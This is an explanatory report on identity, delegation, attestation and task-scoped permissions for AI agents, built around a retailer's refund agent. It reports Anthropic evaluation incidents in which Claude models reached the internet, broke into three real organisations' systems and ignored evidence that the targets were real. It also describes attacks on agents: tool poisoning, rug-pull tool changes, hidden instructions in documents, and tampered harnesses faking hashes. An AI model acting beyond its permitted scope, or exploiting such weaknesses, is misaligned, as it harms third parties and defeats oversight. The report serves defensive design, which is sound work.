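Sometimes an agent isn't acting for an employee. If the refund agent runs every night to retry failed payments, its token should identify the agent itself as the subject, with its sponsor accountable for the run. Naming the last employee who used the agent would make the log false and give the agent rights that nobody had delegated for that job.

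The token still contains nothing about case 881, so it would fit a refund on the wrong order equally well.

### Passing authority to a second agent

Suppose the refund depends on whether a parcel arrived, and the refund agent asks a delivery agent to find out. If the refund agent forwarded its own token, the delivery agent would receive authority to issue refunds. The refund agent's harness should instead obtain a separate token for the delivery agent. In the exchange Red Hat describes, the new token works at a different service, has a narrower scope and expires sooner. Here it would permit only reading the delivery record.

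The delivery agent then exchanges this token for one that the delivery database accepts. The "act" field in the final token contains both agents:

```json
"act": {
  "sub": "spiffe://retailer.example/delivery-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://retailer.example/refund-agent" }
}
```

The outer name belongs to the agent acting now, and the inner name to the one that called it.

Token exchange allows this narrowing but does not require it. The authorization server's policy determines what each new token permits, so the retailer has to write the rule. Under a safe rule, the delivery agent receives a permission only if the employee holds it, the refund agent could already use it for this case, and the delivery agent's own approval allows it. The refund agent must then have permission to read delivery records from the start, even if it always leaves that job to another agent.

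Jones and colleagues treat the inner names, which identify earlier actors, as history only. A service must base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor. If the retailer suspends the refund agent while the delivery agent is working, the delivery database will still allow the read because the delivery agent is active. The authorization server can check every agent in the chain against the registry, but only when it receives a token request. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the first does not automatically cancel the second. A company that wants to stop the whole chain needs its own record of which tokens came from which.

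Different systems may also record the same chain differently. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending and validating a chain over several exchanges, and proposes six formats that differ in how much of the chain they disclose and verify. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds a similar inconsistency between types of token. Both documents are individual drafts, so a company that relies on these chains today should test how its products handle them, for example whether an agent that exchanges its own token twice appears twice in the chain.

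### Standards still in progress

Several groups are trying to fill these gaps, including the IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group, which works on how programs identify themselves to one another. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) describes an identity token that works only with a matching private key, because thieves can reuse a bearer token. It also lets each organisation choose whether an identifier names a program in general or a single running copy. A service that receives the name "refund-agent" therefore has to know whether it refers to all 3,000 copies or to one. The IETF's page for the group, *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*, listed seven active drafts in June 2026.

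Transaction tokens carry the details of one request through all the internal services that handle it. In *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), an outer service accepts an ordinary access token and sends it, with details of the request, to a special token service. That service returns a signed token that lasts minutes at most, and every later service checks it. If the retailer includes the order number and the 60 euros, a later service can detect that someone has changed the amount. This covers part of what DPoP leaves out, if the outer service includes the right details and the later ones check the request against them.

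A program can also request a transaction token for a scheduled job and name a user who isn't present, so the user's name in such a token doesn't prove that the user asked for anything.

In August 2026, the draft by Tulshibagwale and colleagues had the working group's consensus and was awaiting a final write-up. The group planned to send it to the IETF's steering group in December. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes using the "act" field to identify the AI agent in these tokens. This extension is much less advanced and was still an individual draft in May.

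Transaction tokens work within one organisation's systems. A related specification for carrying identity and authorisation between organisations is further along in standardisation. According to *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026), the steering group had approved it by June, and it was waiting for publication.

AAuth is a newer protocol designed for agents. Silverlock describes the protocol's July 2026 draft as covering a separate identity for each running copy of an agent, permissions for individual tools, audit, and approvals that arrive later. It can also attach an optional "mission" to an agent's access. This would tie the credential more closely to the purpose of the work than OAuth's scopes do, but the draft is still unfinished.

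### Proposals for binding agents to people

In early 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed authenticated delegation, which adds agent credentials to OAuth and to OpenID Connect, the related standard for signing in users. According to *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the main addition is a token containing the agent's unique identifier, its capabilities and details of the delegation. A service could learn more about the agent from this token than from an ordinary OAuth client name. South and colleagues' proposal does not include a trial. Lin and colleagues, who offer a competing system, object that the design depends on central identity providers and works poorly across organisations.

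*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, argues that OAuth is adequate when an agent works inside one organisation while its user waits, but weaker when agents cross organisations, continue after the user has gone, or act for several people. South and the other contributors want delegation to replace impersonation, so that agents remain distinguishable from their users.

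The paper also identifies two practical gaps in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a popular standard for connecting models to tools. MCP originally let any program register itself with a tool server, which produced many anonymous clients. It also had no full standard for how a tool server identifies itself to the service behind it, so developers often wrote their own solution. The retailer could therefore identify the refund agent at the tool server but lose that information before the request reached the service behind it. Agents that click and type in a web browser bypass the controls on programming interfaces. The paper is a survey with recommendations and does not measure how well they work.

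Binding Agent ID (BAID) is the most ambitious of these proposals and the only one with measurements. A key proves who holds it but not which program is using it, so Lin and colleagues build an agent's identifier from its owner's identifier, a name, and hashes of its code and security settings, and record the result on a blockchain. The agent checks its owner's face before it starts, then produces a cryptographic proof that the face matched, the settings are the registered ones, and the registered code carried out each step.

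On a laptop-class computer with an Apple M1 chip, the prototype took 15 seconds to prove the face match, 31 to prove the settings, and 38 to 40 to prove each of three conversation turns. Verification took 14 to 93 milliseconds, and both the time and the size of the proof grew with each turn. Producing proofs for a run with 100 turns would take more than an hour, which is far too slow for most checks on individual requests. That delay might be acceptable for a rare and expensive action, such as signing a large contract.

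The prototype tests measured cost and speed but did not include attacks. Even sound proofs show only that the right code ran for the right owner, and that code can still follow a malicious instruction hidden in a document. Binding each agent to one person's face suits a personal assistant better than a refund agent that serves a whole department.

### Whether identity standards are enough

Fisher and Galluzzo see today's identity standards as the foundation for agents. In their view, OAuth, SPIFFE and existing certificate and token formats already let companies issue narrow, short-lived credentials, and DPoP can prevent many kinds of token theft. They expect the standards to evolve, and mention Rich Authorization Requests, an extension that lets a token describe permissions in more detail than a scope can, and transaction tokens, which could help narrow authority as agents pass it on.

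Several readers who commented on the NIST post disagreed that this is enough. David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies argued that after a system has identified an agent and granted it access, it still has to establish authority for the particular action, and should not execute the action if it can't. Another commenter wrote that permissions limit what an agent can reach but not what it does there. A commenter from Hushmesh, which is developing its own approach, argued that an agent working across organisations brings along every weakness in the systems that created it, and that better use of existing standards will not solve this.

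Some of these critics are promoting their own products, but Forbes's distinction is correct. Neither a DPoP proof nor the sample token above shows that case 881 calls for the refund. That isn't a reason to replace the standards, because a checker must identify the agent and the employee before it can look up the agent's registry entry or the employee's rights. Inside one company, the existing standards can identify both reliably, but the company also needs a separate record of what the task permits. The objection about trust between organisations is harder to answer, because the retailer cannot inspect how a supplier protects its keys or decides who receives them.

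### One agent with several users

The sample token can identify only one employee. But many companies now put an agent in a shared channel, where people with different rights give it instructions and read its answers. According to South's paper for the OpenID Foundation, no popular protocol supports this arrangement.

Silverlock gives the example of Alice, who is allowed to see revenue data, and Bob, who is not. The agent uses a document that Bob has no right to open when it summarises a discussion. Bob then asks the agent a question.

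If the agent has the union of Alice's and Bob's permissions, it can use everything that either of them may see, so Bob can get the revenue figures by asking. He could also have the agent make changes that only Alice is allowed to make. If the agent has the intersection, it can use only what both may see. This keeps Bob within his own permissions but makes the agent much less useful to Alice, and the problem gets worse as the group grows. Adding one contractor to a channel of twenty employees could cut the agent off from most of the material the channel was created to discuss.

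Alternatively, the agent can use the permissions of whoever is asking. This works when Bob's request requires a new database query, because the database can check his permissions and refuse. It fails when the agent already has the answer from earlier work for Alice, either in the text the model is processing or in a saved response, because no new request reaches the database. It can also fail if Bob writes an instruction in the discussion and Alice later tells the agent to deal with it, since the agent may then carry out Bob's wishes with Alice's permissions.

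Silverlock suggests labelling each document, tool result and saved answer with its source and the authority under which the agent obtained it. The system would compare these labels with the current user's rights before data reaches the model, and again before an answer leaves. But a model blends its sources when it writes, and Silverlock accepts that nobody can rely on the model to keep the labels attached. The system could apply to each answer every restriction on anything the model had read, but in a long shared conversation that would soon block nearly as much as the intersection does.

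Silverlock concedes that Cloudflare is "not comfortable saying" that anyone can build this kind of access control from end to end today, and he knows of no widely deployed system that does it. The Agent Access Model therefore covers only tasks with a single authority, fixed before the task starts. Under the model, companies with shared agents can either keep each person's work separate or accept the intersection of those people's permissions, with its drawbacks.

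Two studies from 2026 suggest that companies cannot leave the problem to the model. As Silverlock reports, *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, by Yang and colleagues, found that models set priorities inconsistently when users' goals conflicted, and that privacy violations increased over longer conversations. *CI-Work*, by Fu and colleagues, tested agents in simulated office workflows and found privacy violations in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, with leakage of up to 26.7%. With error rates like these, telling an agent to keep Alice's figures from Bob cannot serve as an access control. Until something better exists, the retailer should give each support employee a separate session with the refund agent and keep restricted information out of the shared channel.

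## Checking that the deployment is still the approved one

To tell whether the running refund agent is the approved one, the checker needs a description of the approved version and reliable information about the running copy. A valid SPIRE certificate and an active registry entry are not enough, because the agent could have both even after someone altered it.

### How a known agent changes

An agent can change without getting a new version number. A developer may edit the refund agent's prompt or add a tool. The model provider may point a general name such as "latest" at a newer model. If another company hosts the agent's address-lookup tool, that company may change the tool's code. The agent may keep notes between cases, and a single note such as "customers of this reseller never need proof of purchase" could affect hundreds of later refunds. Someone may open a network connection that the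 approved design kept closed.

Sometimes an agent's surroundings change while the agent stays the same. Shajari (2026) gives the example of a trading agent that its owners tested in calm markets in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*. In a severe market disruption, the agent's model, tools and credentials may all match the approved version, but the tests no longer support letting it trade alone.

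### What the deployment record contains

A deployment record has to cover all of this, and the checker cannot verify every field in the same way. The strongest method is to compare hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and changing one character of the data produces a different hash. For other fields the checker has to rely on a signed statement, a live test or somebody's word. A record for version 14 might look like this:

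| Field | Example | How to compare it |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Container image for version 14 | Hash |
| Origin of the program | Built by the retailer's build service from reviewed source code | Signed statement from the build service |
| Instructions | System prompt | Hash |
| Configuration | Model settings, time limits | Hash |
| Tools | Payment lookup, refund, address lookup | Hash and signature for each definition; trust for code on another company's servers |
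| Model | A dated model name | Hash if the retailer runs the model itself; otherwise trust in the provider |
| Memory | Case notes only, deleted after 90 days | Hash for a fixed set of notes; rules for notes that change |
| Machine | A protected virtual machine | Signed evidence from the hardware |
| Network | Model provider, payment service and address lookup only | Connection tests from inside the environment |
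| Test results | Refunds up to 200 euros, complaints in English | Signed report, plus a judgement on whether it still applies |
| Expiry date | 28 February 2027 | Clock |

Careless hashing causes false denials. The harness adds a case number and a complaint to the prompt for each case, so the record should contain a hash of only the prompt's fixed part. Two configuration files can also hold the same settings in different orders, so the retailer should put the settings into a standard order before hashing them.

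*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) demonstrates a small version of this comparison in a simulation. Just before the model runs, a monitor checks that the model, each tool's module and function name, and the hash of the system prompt match the approved ones. Any mismatch stops the run. The monitor does not measure program files, containers or the host machine, so a tool rewritten under the same names would presumably pass.

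The monitor also runs in the same process as the checks it makes. This is fine in a simulation, but in a real deployment a tampered harness could report the approved hashes no matter what it was running, so the measurement has to come from something the harness cannot alter.

### Remote attestation

Attestation is signed evidence about what software is running and where. Its usual vocabulary comes from RFC 9334, in which Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe three main roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier assesses the evidence, and the relying party uses the result to decide what to allow. For the refund agent, the procedure could run like this:

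1. The retailer gives the verifier the reference values for version 14, meaning the measurements that an unaltered copy should produce. The hardware maker vouches for the chip that will sign the evidence.
2. The machine running the agent (the attester) measures its software and signs the measurements. It includes an unpredictable number that the verifier has just sent, so that nobody can reuse old evidence.
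3. The verifier checks the signature, compares the measurements with the reference values and issues a signed result.
4. The payment service (the relying party) applies its own policy to that result. It might let an unverified copy read payment records but not issue refunds.

Each layer of software measures the next one before starting it, so no layer has to measure itself. In the example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the operating system, and that program measures the core of the operating system. The chain can continue up to an application such as the harness, but the retailer has to extend it that far. If the evidence stops at the operating system, it doesn't cover the refund agent's prompt.

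If the chip and the lower layers are sound, a match proves that the measured parts were identical to the approved ones when they were measured. It doesn't cover unmeasured parts or anything loaded later. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that an agent on attested hardware can still silently acquire new tools. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that governing an agent requires attesting its capabilities as well as its hardware.

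Above all, a match does not show how the model will behave. The approved model with the approved prompt can still follow an instruction hidden in a complaint, because the complaint is new each time. If version 14 had a dangerous flaw when the retailer approved it, it will still pass attestation with that flaw. This check therefore supports the other checks on a request but cannot replace them.

Attestation for agents is also at an early stage. Red Hat wants a system to process a request only if the downstream agent or tool proves that it is running in a trusted state, but reports that many current deployments lack this check. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) combines the RFC 9334 roles with records of what agents did, but its experiment used a software imitation of a security chip, and a hardware study is still to come. The paper lists a format for evidence as a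 proposed internet standard since 2025, while two formats for the verifier's results were still drafts in May 2026.

### When the model belongs to someone else

If the retailer runs its own model, it can hash the file that contains the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. If it uses a model through a provider's interface, it sends text and gets text back. The reply usually includes a model name, but this is only the provider's statement.

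*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* describes three ways to verify that the declared model produced an output. One is for the provider to run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that can sign measurements of what it has loaded. This gives the strongest guarantee, but most current model interfaces don't offer it. Another is to run the declared model again on the recorded inputs and compare the outputs, which is only an approximate check. A customer without the weights would have to rerun the inputs through the same provider, and a provider that had quietly changed the model could use the changed one both times.

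The third way is for the provider to produce a cryptographic proof of the model's complete computation, which the customer can verify without running the model. Like Lin and colleagues' proofs that registered code had run, this would probably take too long for most requests.

For now, the retailer mostly has to trust the provider that the model field is accurate, though it can limit how much. It should request a dated model name instead of a general one, and refuse to continue if the reply contains a different name. A contract can require the provider to give notice before changing or withdrawing the model. The retailer can also run 200 old refund cases with known outcomes every night and investigate if the results get worse. This will detect a large change but probably miss a subtle one, since a model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed.

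Another option is to attest the program around the model. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a publicly known wrapper program that runs in a trusted execution environment and handles all of a private agent's inputs and outputs. Each response comes with a fresh signed document containing a measurement of the wrapper and a hash of the input and response. A user can then verify that the response passed through a particular safety check, called a guardrail.

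The agent inside the wrapper can change completely without affecting the measurement, which is both the method's appeal and its weakness. The retailer could prove that every refund had gone through its check on amounts, whichever model had asked for the refund, but not that the check had reached the right answer.

### From source code to launch

Attestation compares a running program with reference values, so the retailer also needs to know where the approved program came from. Signed build provenance is a record of that origin, signed by the service that builds the program from source code. It lists the source revision, the build steps and the hash of the resulting program. Without it, someone could have harmless source code reviewed and then launch a program built from different code.

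Before the retailer's container system starts a copy of the refund agent, it runs an admission check. It verifies the signature on the build statement and compares the hashes of the program, prompt and configuration with those in the deployment record. It also confirms that the record hasn't expired and that the registry entry is active. If any of these checks fails, the copy does not start.

An admission check works well for the refund agent because each copy runs for only a few minutes, so the result is never very old. An agent that runs for weeks needs further checks while it runs. An admission check also has no effect on a copy that a developer starts on a laptop, outside the container system. To block such a copy, the payment service must require evidence that only an admitted copy can provide.

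Prompts and tool settings are often kept in a web console, where an authorised person can change them without review. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) presents an open-source platform that keeps them in files instead. The files define the agent's prompt, model, tools, secrets and storage using Terraform, a widely used tool for describing computer infrastructure as code. A team can then review each change, see who made it and return to an earlier version. The retailer can also draw most of its deployment record from these files.

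In Agyn, a new message to an idle agent starts a copy from the latest definition. By default the platform stops a copy after five minutes without activity, so a busy copy may keep running on an older definition after an urgent fix. The platform keeps the agent's stored files after the stop and attaches them to the next copy. An agent with a newly approved prompt may therefore start work with notes it wrote under the old one, and reviewing the definition will not show what those notes contain.

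Benkovich and Valkov compare Agyn's features with those of four other platforms but do not report attack tests. Keeping definitions as code establishes only what the team intended to run, so the retailer still has to compare those definitions with what is running.

### Tools that change after approval

An agent that uses MCP asks each tool server for a list of its tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and expected inputs, but no proof of who wrote them. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes two resulting attacks. In tool poisoning, a malicious tool copies the name and description of a trusted one. In a rug pull, a provider changes a tool after it has been approved. The paper's example of a rug pull is a wallpaper tool that later starts searching the user's documents for financial information while still labelled version 1.0.

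ETDI, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, requires the provider to sign each tool definition, including its version and the permissions the tool needs. The client checks the signature, then compares the version and hash with those the user approved. The user must approve the definition again if its version changes, or if its content changes while the version stays the same. The definition can also include a hash of the tool's interface with the system behind it, so a change to that interface also changes the definition.

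Signatures work well against impostors, who would need the real provider's private key. They are weaker against a rug pull by the provider itself. The wallpaper tool could start copying documents while its description and interface stayed the same, and the signature and hashes would still match. To detect that, the retailer would have to run the tool's code on its own systems, get attestation from the provider or monitor where the tool sends data.

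The paper's sample procedure also leaves it to policy whether to accept a version older than the approved one. The retailer should refuse older versions by default, because an attacker could otherwise offer a correctly signed one with a known flaw. Asking the user to approve each change would add to the stream of prompts that Fisher and Galluzzo warn about, and a support employee has no way to judge a change to a payment tool. In a company, the harness should block the changed tool and send the new definition to the team that approved the old one.

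Bhatt and colleagues provide code to show that the design is feasible but no measurements of how many attacks it stops. They also assume that the user and the host application are trustworthy, but a tampered harness could skip the comparison.

### A test environment that was not isolated

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a serious mismatch between the intended and real environments in exercises where Claude models had to break into fictional targets. The prompts stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access. But after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the exercises, the machines had internet access, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

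Most of the comparisons described so far would not have caught this, because the models and prompts could match a deployment record exactly. A hash of the network configuration would have helped only if someone had first checked that the approved configuration was closed. Otherwise the hash would have matched, showing only that the wrong configuration had not changed.

Comparing the intended network boundary with what the machine could actually reach could have caught the mismatch. Before the model starts, a small program inside the environment tries to connect to outside addresses by every available route. If any connection succeeds other than the one to the model, the run doesn't start. Anthropic said in July that carefully validating all internet access paths beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

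Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation and to monitor network activity during the run. It also recommends writing "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". The recommended wording remains correct whatever the network does, because it is an instruction rather than a claim about the deployment. A prompt should not contain such claims unless something checks them.

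Finding the mismatch afterwards took far more work than a connection test would have. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. After finding a fourth incident in those runs, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review 9.2 million of them, and found no further cases of similar severity.

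In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It revised this view in September, after a closer investigation found that the models had disregarded evidence that the targets were real and had acted recklessly. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

The September assessment also illustrates why a matching measurement cannot predict behaviour. One model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real. When Anthropic reran the same model from earlier points in the transcript, the model continued the attack in most runs.

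### When the evidence stops applying

The deployment record for version 14 includes test results for refunds up to 200 euros and complaints in English. Suppose the retailer opens a shop in Poland and starts receiving complaints in Polish. The test report is still genuine and unexpired, but it contains no evidence about how the agent handles them.

Shajari's system, Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), treats these as separate conditions. Evidence is valid if it is authentic and current, and applicable if its assumptions fit the present situation. Only evidence that meets both conditions can support a claim such as "this agent handles refunds reliably". In simplified form:

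```
usable evidence   = evidence that is valid AND applies to the current state
supported claims  = claims that the usable evidence supports
current authority = F(ceiling, current state, usable evidence,
                      supported claims, policy)
current authority ≤ ceiling
```

The ceiling is the most authority that the person or organisation responsible for the agent will ever allow it, and the last line means that current authority cannot be more permissive than the ceiling in any respect. Good test results can restore or increase authority below the ceiling, but only authorised people can raise the ceiling. Policy determines how much authority the claims justify, so two companies can set different limits from the same evidence.

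When an agent's authority changes, earlier approvals may be out of date. ACCA therefore gives each state of an agent's authority a number, called an authority epoch. In Shajari's example, the system approves an order under epoch 41 and places it in a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42. When the order reaches the enforcement point, the numbers don't match, so the order fails. It needs a completely new decision under epoch 42, even though nobody has edited the policy.

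For the retailer, this could cover the hours between approving a refund at 9:40 and paying it at 18:00. The drawback is that the prototype uses one number for all of an agent's authority. If the limit falls from 200 to 100 euros at noon, everything in the queue fails and needs a new decision, including the 60-euro refund for order 4471, which is under the new limit. Shajari suggests separate numbers for different tasks or resources as a possible extension.

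Sometimes one approval changes but the agent's general authority doesn't, so the epoch doesn't advance. Shajari describes an $8,000 order, within a $10,000 limit, that loses its compliance clearance while it waits. ACCA's design includes a second version number for such cases, but the prototype does not implement it.

Shajari tested the prototype in an open-source trading program with a simulated broker:

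| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent requested an undeclared type of trade, and a trade in options, which were outside its scope | The system refused both before they reached the broker |
| A less-tested model replaced the approved one | The agent's authority shrank |
| The market entered conditions that the evidence did not cover | The order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and live trading stopped; authority recovered when the market did |
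| Two policies responded to the same change | One allowed $1,000 and no live trading, the other $5,000 with live trading |
| Someone changed the colour theme of a dashboard | Nothing changed, and an earlier approval still worked |
| An approval from epoch 1 arrived during epoch 2 | The gateway refused it, and the broker received no call |

All 93 tests in the code repository passed. Of these, 48 cover the trading set-up and 25 cover the general mechanisms. Shajari excludes the other 20, which cover security operations, from the paper's claims. Comparing two epochs took about 0.08 microseconds, and recalculating authority took about 3.6 microseconds. These timings come from the security configuration and leave out networks, databases and gathering evidence, which would take most of the time in practice.

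These are regression tests, so they show that the program does what its author specified. Shajari wrote both the framework and the tests, has patent applications pending in this area, and did not compare ACCA with a well-built alternative. The tests also fed each change directly into the system. In real use, the epoch stays at 41 until someone notices that Polish complaints have started to arrive. ACCA also reacts only to dependencies that someone has declared. If nobody had recorded that the refund tests covered only English, the new shop would not affect the agent's authority.

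The broker test is also limited because the gateway checked the epoch before calling a broker that the prototype controlled. With a real broker, authority could change just after that check, and the order would still go through unless the broker also compared the epoch numbers.

### Routine updates and agents that learn

If the retailer refused every difference from the deployment record, the refund agent would fail as soon as it saved a note. The record therefore has to specify which changes need no approval, which need tests and which need a person's decision. A sensible way to sort them is to ask which evidence each change affects:

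| Change | Rule |
|---|---|
| The agent saves an ordinary case note | Allow it within the approved limits on memory |
| A security fix to a software library | Approve it automatically if the signed build passes the standard tests |
| New wording in the prompt | Rerun the refund tests and have a second person review the change |
| A new model | Allow reading only until the refund tests pass |
| A new tool or network destination | Require a person's approval before launch |
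| The agent writes itself a new procedure | Keep the procedure in a test environment until someone other than the agent has evaluated it |

During an update, old and new copies of the agent will run side by side. To avoid false denials, the record can list both versions 14 and 15 as approved, with version 14's approval ending two days later. The end date prevents the old version from staying approved because everyone forgot about it.

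Agents that learn are harder to check because their behaviour can change without a release. Shajari says a system should track learned skills, routing rules and instructions for helper agents, as well as the model and prompt. After a relevant change, the company can withdraw the agent's important permissions until new tests pass, or keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies. If the original tests explicitly covered this kind of learning, the agent may be able to keep all its permissions.

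The second option seems best for the refund agent. If the agent learns a new way to judge damaged goods, it can keep reading payment records and refunding missing parcels while a person approves refunds for damage. Shajari adds that deciding whether to activate a learned change is separate from deciding what the changed agent may do. The agent can supply evidence for both decisions, but it must not judge whether that evidence is sufficient. ACCA's tests included a replaced model but no agent that learned while working, so these rules remain proposals.

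Such rules also depend on reviewers keeping up. Anthropic reports that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and flagged problems in over 10% of the environments in use. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. A retailer that sends every wording change to the same two reviewers can expect similar mistakes, so it should automate low-risk approvals and have the reviewers focus on new tools and models.

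An attacker could also exploit a system that reduces authority at every sign of trouble. Shajari warns that someone could deliberately trigger alarms to repeatedly shrink an agent's authority and cancel its pending work. The response should therefore depend on how strong the evidence is. If the hash of the refund agent's program doesn't match, the retailer should stop that copy immediately. If a monitor merely finds some of the agent's notes suspicious, the retailer can require human approval for refunds while someone reads them.

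## Setting a task's permissions before it starts

The sample token for case 881 would also fit a refund on the wrong order, so the checker needs the task grant to determine whether the case calls for a particular request. The grant lists the permitted operations and resources and sets limits on amounts and time. The checker refuses any request outside those terms.

When permissions are set before a task starts, nothing the agent reads later can influence them. But at that point nobody knows exactly what the agent will need.

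### Combining four sets of limits

Several parties have a say in what the refund agent may do. The retailer has rules for refund cases, the employee has certain rights, the agent's own approval covers certain work, and the payment service has a policy of its own. In Cloudflare's Agent Access Model, Silverlock combines such limits by intersection, so the grant contains an operation only if every party permits it:

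```
task grant = task template ∩ user's rights ∩ agent's rights
             ∩ resource owner's policy
```

For case 881, the calculation might look like this:

| Source | Operations | Orders | Refund limit | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template for refund cases | Read payment, read delivery record, issue refund | The order in the case | 200 euros | Ten minutes |
| Employee's rights | The same three, plus edit customer details | All orders in the employee's region | 500 euros | End of the shift |
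| Agent's rights | The same three, plus look up address | All orders | 200 euros | 28 February 2027 |
| Policy of the payment and delivery services | Read payment without the card number, read delivery record, issue refund | Orders from the last 90 days | The amount the customer paid | None |
| **Task grant** | **Read payment without the card number, read delivery record, issue refund** | **4471** | **60 euros** | **Ten minutes** |

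The program that creates the grant looks up the 60 euros in the order system before the model runs. The employee could refund up to 500 euros by hand, but the agent can't refund that much on this case. If the employee had no right to issue refunds, the grant would contain only the two read permissions, and the harness could report the problem before starting the agent.

Some tasks involve an amount that nobody can look up in advance. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to transfer a quarter of one bank balance to another account. No fixed scope can express this, because the amount depends on the balance. The paper proposes treating the user's concrete task as the authorisation, so that each server permits only what the task requires. A hand-written grant can do something similar by stating the rule "a quarter of the balance" instead of a fixed amount.

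*Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a more formal version of the intersection. A scope S consists of permitted resources R, permitted types of action A, permitted classes of data D and forbidden combinations of actions X. Two scopes combine like this:

```
S1 ⊓ S2 = (R1 ∩ R2, A1 ∩ A2, D1 ∩ D2, X1 ∪ X2)
```

Each agent in a chain can narrow permissions or add prohibitions, but it can't remove a restriction set earlier. Keeping resources and actions in separate lists is risky because every listed action could then apply to every listed resource. If an employee may read all orders but refund only those from the German shop, the program has to calculate the intersection of permissions separately for reading and refunding.

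The 60-euro limit also has to apply to the whole task, or the agent could issue the same refund ten times. Zhou and Zhang recommend checking a shared limit and reserving part of it in one indivisible step before each operation, so that two agents can't both claim the last 60 euros. If the payment service doesn't respond, the amount should stay reserved until someone finds out whether the refund went through.

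### Keeping the limits in the credential

A precise grant is useless if the credential reduces it to a general permission to "issue refunds". Zhou and Zhang state that, in general, the credentials and checks together must not allow any effect that the approved grant forbids. The credentials and checks may be stricter than the grant, but this blocks some useful work.

OAuth's extension for Rich Authorization Requests, published as RFC 9396, can carry much of this detail. Instead of relying on a short scope name, the harness sends the authorization server a structured list of what it needs, and the server can put the approved version into the token. For the payment service, the list could be:

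```json
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "refund_case",
    "locations": ["https://payments.retailer.example"],
    "actions": ["read_payment", "issue_refund"],
    "identifier": "order-4471",
    "limit": { "currency": "EUR", "total": "60.00" }
  }
]
```

The standard defines the general fields, but "limit" is the retailer's own addition, so the payment service needs code to interpret and enforce it. The service also has to keep a running total of what the agent has spent, because a token can't record it.

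Some limits don't belong in a token. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege has to cover which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the tool, the tool's arguments, how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent receives. Withholding the card number limits the data that comes back, so the payment service or the harness has to remove the number from the response.

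### Where the permissions come from

The simplest source of a task's permissions is a template that a person writes once for each kind of task. Silverlock favours this approach because the number of policies then depends on the number of different tasks, not the number of runs. The retailer's 3,000 copies of the refund agent need one template, which an auditor can read. OpenFGA's *task based authorization* describes how to add this to an existing permission system. The task holds its own permissions, and the application checks the user's access and the task's access separately. Templates suit repetitive work, but nobody can write one for every task a general assistant might receive.

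The retailer could also look at past activity, examining the agent's last thousand runs and permitting only the access it used. This takes little work, but the logs record what the agent did, which may be more than it needed. If the agent always opened the customer's whole order history, the new grant would permit that too. A new agent also has no logs to examine. Logs are therefore more useful for correcting an existing template than for writing a new one.

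*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) derives permissions from the agent's plan. The agent submits the calls it intends to make, and a solver finds the set of OAuth scopes that covers them with the lowest total weight, where a scope's weight is the number of operations it allows. The solver compares combinations of scopes because they overlap, so picking the narrowest scope for each call doesn't always give the lowest total. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorised in more than one way. The user then approves any missing scopes once, for the session or permanently.

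The cost measure is a weak point, because it can assign a lower cost to a scope that allows one destructive operation than to a scope that allows ten harmless ones. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute another measure but, as *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out, they don't discuss whether there is only one best set of permissions. Permission to read every calendar and permission to edit a single one might each be enough for a task, and neither includes the other. MiniScope also can't stop an agent from making a different call, or using different arguments, within a scope the user has approved.

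A model can also read the task and decide what access it requires. In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025), a trusted proxy captures the user's original request and passes it to the authorization server. When the agent asks for access to several tools, a model at the server judges whether each tool suits the task, and the server issues a token for only those that do.

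*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system from Google in which the model writes a whole policy. The model sees the user's request and information that the developer trusts, such as file names and e-mail addresses. It does not see the contents of e-mails. If Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work e-mails, the policy might allow it to send mail only from Alice, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbid it to delete anything. Ordinary code then checks each action against these rules. The policy also includes a reason for each rule, which a person can review.

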